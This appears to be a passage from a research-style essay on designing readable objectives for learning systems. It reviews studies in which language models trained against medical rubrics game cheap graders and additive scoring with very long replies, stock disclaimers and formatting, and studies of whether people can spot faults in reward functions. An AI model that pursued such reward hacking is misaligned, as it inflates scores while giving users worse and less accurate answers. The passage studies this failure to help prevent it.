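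In the reaching task, the true reward does not depend on joint speeds, so a designer can exclude them. When Tien and colleagues removed all the irrelevant inputs, the agent's performance improved drastically. The same step did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant and had to be kept.

The feeding task also shows that a simple form can make an error unavoidable. Suppose the objective is a weight multiplied by the signed difference. It can reward moving the spoon in one direction or the other, but it can't reward stopping at the mouth. If the training runs approach from the front, the best weight sends the spoon behind the head. If the input is the distance instead, the same one-weight formula gives the highest score to a spoon at the mouth. Avoiding the error with this formula therefore depends on someone knowing which input to use. A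 flexible network could learn an objective that peaks at the mouth from either input if the data included enough runs from behind.

Trees can still contain spurious terms, but they limit how much reward some of these terms can give. For example, a tree might wrongly add a point when a joint turns faster than some threshold. Spinning the joint ten times faster would earn nothing more, so the agent would have less reason to take the behaviour to extremes.

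Length is almost impossible to exclude from objectives for text. A linear score can include it as a feature, a tree can split on it, and a probe can find it in a network's activations. Removing it from a list of named features doesn't help much if the list still contains "enough detail". Rubrics have the same weakness, because a reply that mentions more things is likely to satisfy more criteria.

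### Language models trained against rubrics

Optimising an opaque reward model beyond a certain point makes replies worse by the standard of a better judge, even as their scores rise. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that developers try to limit the problem, for example by combining several reward models. Experiments from 2026 showed the same pattern with rubrics that anyone can read.

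*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade each criterion. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded replies to separate medical questions. The stronger model's score reached 31.2% of the weighted criteria at step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same replies kept rising, to 72%. With science rubrics, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

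The researchers suggest that a fixed list of criteria gives the model a stable target. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a model that opens every answer with bullet points is rewarded each time. They therefore dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step. This raised the later scores on science questions by up to 7 points, but the best version still fell 16 points from its peak.

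Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the grader from faults in the rubric. To measure grader errors, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Common errors included accepting half of a two-part requirement and treating an implied claim as stated.

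The rubrics remained flawed even with a better grader. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three language models used as judges chose the trained model's replies on 85.8% of requests when they judged by the rubric, but chose the original model's replies on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Because all three judges are language models, they could share a bias, for instance against long answers.

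The likely cause is that the rubrics put little weight on penalising errors or unwanted content, which someone could have noticed by reading them. Such penalties made up only 8.6% of the weight, while criteria that reward a reply for containing something made up 90.2%. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can be bloated or subtly false. Some criteria rewarded advice to consult a healthcare provider. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy such a criterion by adding a standard disclaimer, without reasoning about safety. A chatbot trained this way would probably warn the user who wants to stop taking blood thinners, but it might attach the same warning to a note about vitamins.

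In these studies, the rubric, which is the readable part of the objective, left things out, and the grader, which is opaque, introduced spurious terms. None of the studies trained the same model against a rubric and a reward model under equal conditions, so they don't establish which is easier to exploit.

### Why adding up criteria makes exploitation easier

The way a program combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics that add up points across criteria. The model's score on such rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria for whether the reply got the main decision right for that user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury advice about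 seeking care in a long text.

When a rubric's score is a sum of points, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by satisfying several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for the blood-thinner request has ten criteria worth a point each, and one is to recommend speaking to the clinic. A long reply that satisfies every criterion except that one scores 9, while a shorter reply that satisfies it and six others scores 7. Now suppose four of the criteria, including the one about the clinic, count only if the reply satisfies all four. The long reply drops to 6, while the shorter one keeps its 7 points if it satisfies those four.

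Grouping the criteria in this way, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary rubrics. Both scores are better than the plain sum's, but the first is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

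Other remedies were less effective. Making the answers 42% shorter barely changed appropriateness. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. This is a practical example of the difficulty with holding omitted attributes fixed, since penalising all change also prevents the improvements developers want.

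The damage was limited to some tasks. Judges who compared medical replies without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model's, but they almost always preferred the trained model's writing. This fits the earlier contrast between drug warnings, which should take precedence, and poems, whose small merits add up.

The researchers could also detect the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the score changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run the same test on an opaque reward model, but a rubric also shows which criteria caused the change in score.

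### Detecting a class that is too narrow

Learning methods usually look for the best function in a class without asking whether any of them is good enough. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way to ask. Their robot assumes that the probability of a person demonstrating a movement is proportional to

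exp(−β × cost of the movement under θ).

θ is a possible list of weights on the features the robot knows about, and β is how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights. If β is 0, the person follows them no more closely than random behaviour would. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. If β is low for every possible θ, the person probably cares about something the features leave out.

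In one example, the robot moved a cup to a table, and its objective had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. From a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β. A real person's slightly clumsy demonstration gave the same weights and a moderately high β. Another demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance to the body was not one of the features. The robot found all weights about equally plausible and gave β its lowest values. It could then stop and ask, or ignore the demonstration to avoid learning something false from it.

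The method works best with narrow classes. With a more flexible class, some function will usually fit each demonstration fairly well, and the robot may treat the remaining error as noise. Bobu and colleagues say that only much more human input can then reveal the problem. A small class is more likely to omit something, but the omission is easier to detect.

A similar check could work for preference pairs. No single weight on warnings fits both the blood-thinner and the gym request. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the best weight is 0, and the objective predicts a 50% chance for every choice, as it would if the judges chose at random. A developer could show the judges the same pairs again. If they give the same answers, noise can't explain the poor fit, and the objective must lack something that the judges consider. The check would miss a consideration that matters in only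 a few pairs, because leaving it out would hardly affect the overall fit.

A poor fit can also mean that the developer has the wrong model of how preferences lead to behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild errors in this model can lead to very large errors in the reward inferred from someone's actions. Their companion paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that nobody can entirely remove errors in the model of behaviour, because a perfect model would require answers to many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

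Their results concern the model of behaviour, so they don't show that narrow classes of rewards are harmful. They do mean that widening the class won't solve the problem if the developer misunderstands how people choose. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data isn't a simple solution either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that a method that learns the reward and the model of behaviour together, and favours simple explanations, will always allow some explanations that fit the data but misrepresent what the person wants. Before adding features to a restricted objective that fits badly, a developer should therefore check how the judges make their choices, for example by testing whether they compare what happens in two clips or where each clip seems to be heading.

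## Whether people who read an objective find its faults

A readable objective prevents harm only if someone reads it, understands what it rewards, notices its faults and corrects them without causing new harm. The case for every auditable form of objective assumes that people will do all four.

The rule list gives −1 to any warning for a user who feels fine, and this rule comes above the one about danger. To find the fault, a reader has to reach that line, work out that it overrides the one below, and realise that a person can feel fine and still need their blood thinners. Their correction must also not add warnings to notes about vitamins.

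Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone reads the faulty line, a 70% chance that they then understand it, a 50% chance that they then notice the fault, and an 80% chance that they then correct it without causing new harm. The overall chance of a good correction is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 25%, even though each step is at least 50% likely. Guaranteeing that someone reads the line would raise the overall chance only to 28%, while raising the chance of noticing the fault from 50% to 75% would raise it to about 38%.

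Researchers have found real faults by reading, such as voters' dislike of refusals in preference data and a tolerance for inaccuracy in rubrics extracted from a reward model. But these researchers were specialists looking for faults, and experiments with other readers have had less encouraging results.

### Understanding what an objective rewards

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on specifications written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Each of 62 participants saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose.

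Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A person auditing a learned objective could make the same mistake by checking that a good reply scores highly without looking for a bad reply that scores just as well.

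Participants did about equally well with formulas, indented English and decision trees (the differences were not significant), although they tended to prefer the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

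The 45% doesn't carry over directly to trees, because checking every possible plan is harder than working out which of two replies a short tree ranks higher. Training might also help, though Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, and their paper's title, which begins *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggests that people still found the logic difficult.

Experts can misjudge much shorter objectives, including their own. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The objective is four numbers, one for each combination of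 hunger and thirst.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best strategy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible and the best state has the highest reward. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for the walk and about 10 for eating until it becomes thirsty, then loses 9 on the way back. The round trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, while staying at the water can earn 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

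Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. A person can therefore understand every number in an objective and still not know what behaviour it rewards.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) used the same game to test whether people could at least choose the better of two rewards. The 11 participants, who had all done research on reinforcement learning, could also watch 12 clips of the game that an expert had supposedly ranked. They chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 55% did no better than chance. One complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The sample is small, and three participants made no mistakes.

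*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that the more features a reward had, the less well people understood it and the more demanding the work was for them. Showing people the reward directly worked well however many features it had. Grouping related features also helped, especially with complex rewards.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to measure the drawback of grouping by varying how much detail each summary of a reward kept. More detailed summaries tended to increase people's workload. Summaries that predicted the reward less accurately tended to leave people with a poorer understanding of which features mattered.

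For example, suppose an objective scores a warning +2 for each of three medicines that are dangerous to stop and −1 for each of seven that are not. A summary that groups all ten as "medicines" would give the average, −0.1. A reader would conclude that the objective is almost indifferent to warnings about medicines, which is wrong for all ten.

More explanation doesn't reliably help either. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed people an agent playing a strategy game, along with a display of what it was attending to, a display of the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both displays understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither, but in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

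### Noticing what is wrong

Even people who understand a model well may not notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The simplest formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

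People who saw this short formula were the best at predicting the model's output. The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because the formula had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who saw a black box.

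In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had no such step, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. Auditors of a learned objective could likewise write down their own verdicts on some difficult requests before reading the objective.

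These participants were members of the public who used the model to price apartments, and nobody asked them to look for faults in its formula. The researchers were looking for faults, and they saw from the formula's weight on bathrooms that the model would overvalue an apartment with too many of them. They designed the test apartment around this fault, and add that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency may therefore help someone trying to break a model more than someone trying to use it.

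Readers also tend to approve what they see. Siu and colleagues' participants accepted too many bad specifications. The film-goers mentioned earlier preferred profiles of their tastes that predicted their choices no better than the alternatives. A developer who asks "Does this look right?" will probably hear yes too often. Siu and colleagues suggest giving people several specifications and asking which one is valid.

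### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

A wrong term is easier to notice than a missing one because it is written in the objective. Someone who reads that an objective adds a point for any warning can ask whether it should. If the objective doesn't mention danger, the reader has to think of danger unaided. A short objective omits almost everything, so the reader must also work out which omissions matter.

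If the chance of noticing an omission is 10%, rather than the 50% used in the earlier calculation, the overall chance of a good correction falls from 25% to 5%. Adding readers helps only if they think of different things, since ten engineers who have never taken blood thinners might all miss the same danger.

A well-chosen case can reveal an omission in an objective. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The car may have learned a reward that depends on pedestrians but not on dogs. It would then behave correctly in every case in the data, but might not stop for a dog on its own.

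In one method, a person picks a situation, and the system reports its reward and how much each feature contributed. If the person picks a pedestrian with dogs, they will see that dogs have little weight and can reject the explanation. But they have to choose a situation with dogs in it and recognise that the low weight is a problem. The method assumes that the person's feedback is accurate.

### Simple checks that found faults

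The most favourable evidence comes from people who did arithmetic as well as reading. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for written rewards and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. In one check, they compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total.

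They then calculated how often a car could crash before each objective would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 100 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one third. This reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on 60% of its trips.

Even the strictest of the nine published rewards allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply, but the other eight show that a short formula can be badly wrong.

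The check required no training and only one well-chosen comparison. The people who designed these rewards could have made that comparison too, but most of them either hadn't or hadn't acted on it. A readable form makes a fault easy to check for once someone has thought to look. Knox and colleagues also had to write to the designers for missing details, because only one of the ten papers they studied most closely had fully described its problem.

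Their list counts a missing consideration only as a warning, whereas failing a check such as the one on the parked car identifies a definite problem. To find omissions, they recommend comparing the objective with a list of things that matter, such as passenger comfort and fuel consumption. People then have to write a complete list rather than notice a gap in the objective. This may be easier because they can build up the list over many projects.

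Muslimani and colleagues automated the comparison of outcomes. When there are no ties, their score is

(pairs ranked as the person ranks them − pairs ranked the other way) / (number of pairs).

In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward gets the other five of the six pairs right, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

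Participants in the hunger game study chose the better reward 93% of the time when they could see this score for both rewards, compared with 65% when they could not. But the calculation uses only the totals an objective assigns, so it would work equally well for an opaque objective. The improvement is therefore evidence for testing objectives on ranked examples. It also suggests that reading alone is a weak check, even when the objective is only four numbers long. The score would still miss any consideration that made no difference in the ranked examples.

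Software can suggest examples that people wouldn't think of. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes driving situations in which a reward might go wrong. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but led the self-driving car to crash. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they don't show how well a person would use the suggestions. Such tools may still be necessary, since *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it is impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

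### Correcting a fault without adding another

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study kept editing their rewards and often made them worse. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With one participant's early version, an agent spent about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, compared with about 1,000 when the same algorithm used the version the participant submitted.

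The researchers tested every reward with algorithms they chose themselves, so some of the final versions may have worked well with the participants' choices. But an edit that helps in one training setup can do harm in another, and the four numbers don't show this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how systems learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback improved a system.

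A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed set of cases and listing every verdict that an edit changes. If someone fixes the blood-thinner fault by adding two points for any warning about a medicine, the list will show that notes about vitamins now get warnings too. If the objective is a complete set of rules, a program can compute this list exactly. If a language model applies the principles, some of the listed changes will come from the model's inconsistency rather than the edit.

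### Objectives too long for one person to read

Some objectives are too long to be practical to read. One person would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, to read the 10,000 rubrics described earlier, at ten criteria per rubric and ten seconds per criterion. Several people could divide up the rubrics, but then nobody would see how the parts fit together.

Imitative generalisation is a proposal for using AI to help people judge a text of this size. Paul Christiano first described it under the name "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes developed it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. They worry that people can label only the cases they understand, and that a neural network may extend those labels to new cases in ways nobody would endorse. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano attributes this to a mismatch between the network's prior, which is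 its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, and people's beliefs about which patterns are plausible.

The method therefore searches for a text z, which can be very long, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels:

1. A model proposes a text z.
2. People judge how plausible z is, without looking at the labels.
3. People use z to predict the label of each training case.
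4. The search keeps the z with the highest value of log(plausibility of z) + the sum of log(probability people give to each correct label).
5. People use that z to judge new cases.

Since people could not do all this work for a huge text, models trained to imitate their judgments would do most of it.

Suppose every medical request in the training data concerns something dangerous to stop. One text states that warnings are good in medical conversations, and another that they are good when stopping could cause harm. Both fit the labels equally well, so a network might learn either pattern. If people find the text about harm 20 times as plausible, it scores higher by ln 20, or about 3.0.

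This advantage can disappear if the labels are biased. If judges slightly overrate all medical warnings, people using the text about medical conversations might give the judges' labels an average probability of 0.81 instead of 0.80. Over 1,000 labels, that text would gain 1,000 × ln(0.81/0.80), or about 12.4, in log probability, which is enough to overcome the advantage. People's sense of what is plausible can decide between texts that fit the labels almost equally well, but a small, consistent bias in a large dataset will outweigh it.

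When an objective is readable from the start, people inspect the same text that is used as the objective, whereas a model's explanation of its own predictions may not describe how it made them.

There are several objections:

- People are bad at judging how likely even simple claims are, and a long text combines thousands of them. Nor can they judge each claim separately and combine the results, because claims interact, just as the rule about users who feel fine does harm only above the rule about danger. People might instead judge whether each change makes the text more or less plausible, but it is unclear how far this would help.
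- If some knowledge can't be put into words, the text will predict less well than a network, and developers will be tempted to use the network.
- The search looks for a text that scores highly with models imitating people. Like any optimisation against a learned objective, it could find texts that exploit those models' mistakes.
- A system might still act on knowledge that isn't in the text. A discussion of *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests restricting the system to the readable knowledge, but this depends on finding a reliable way to get a model to reveal what it knows.

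Barnes accepts that so many serious questions remain open that this is a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

A more modest use of AI is to have a model criticise an objective while a person decides which criticisms are right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) tested this approach on summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Critiques seem well suited to finding omissions, because recognising that a suggested consideration matters is easier than thinking of it.

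How much critiques help depends on how often reviewers notice omissions without them. If critiques raised the chance of noticing an omission by half, from 10% to 15%, the overall chance of a good correction in the earlier example would rise only from 5% to 8%. A model that helped to write a rubric may also overlook the same things when criticising it. Developers could measure the benefit of critiques by deleting a known criterion, such as the advice to speak to the clinic, and counting how many reviewers ask for it with and without them.
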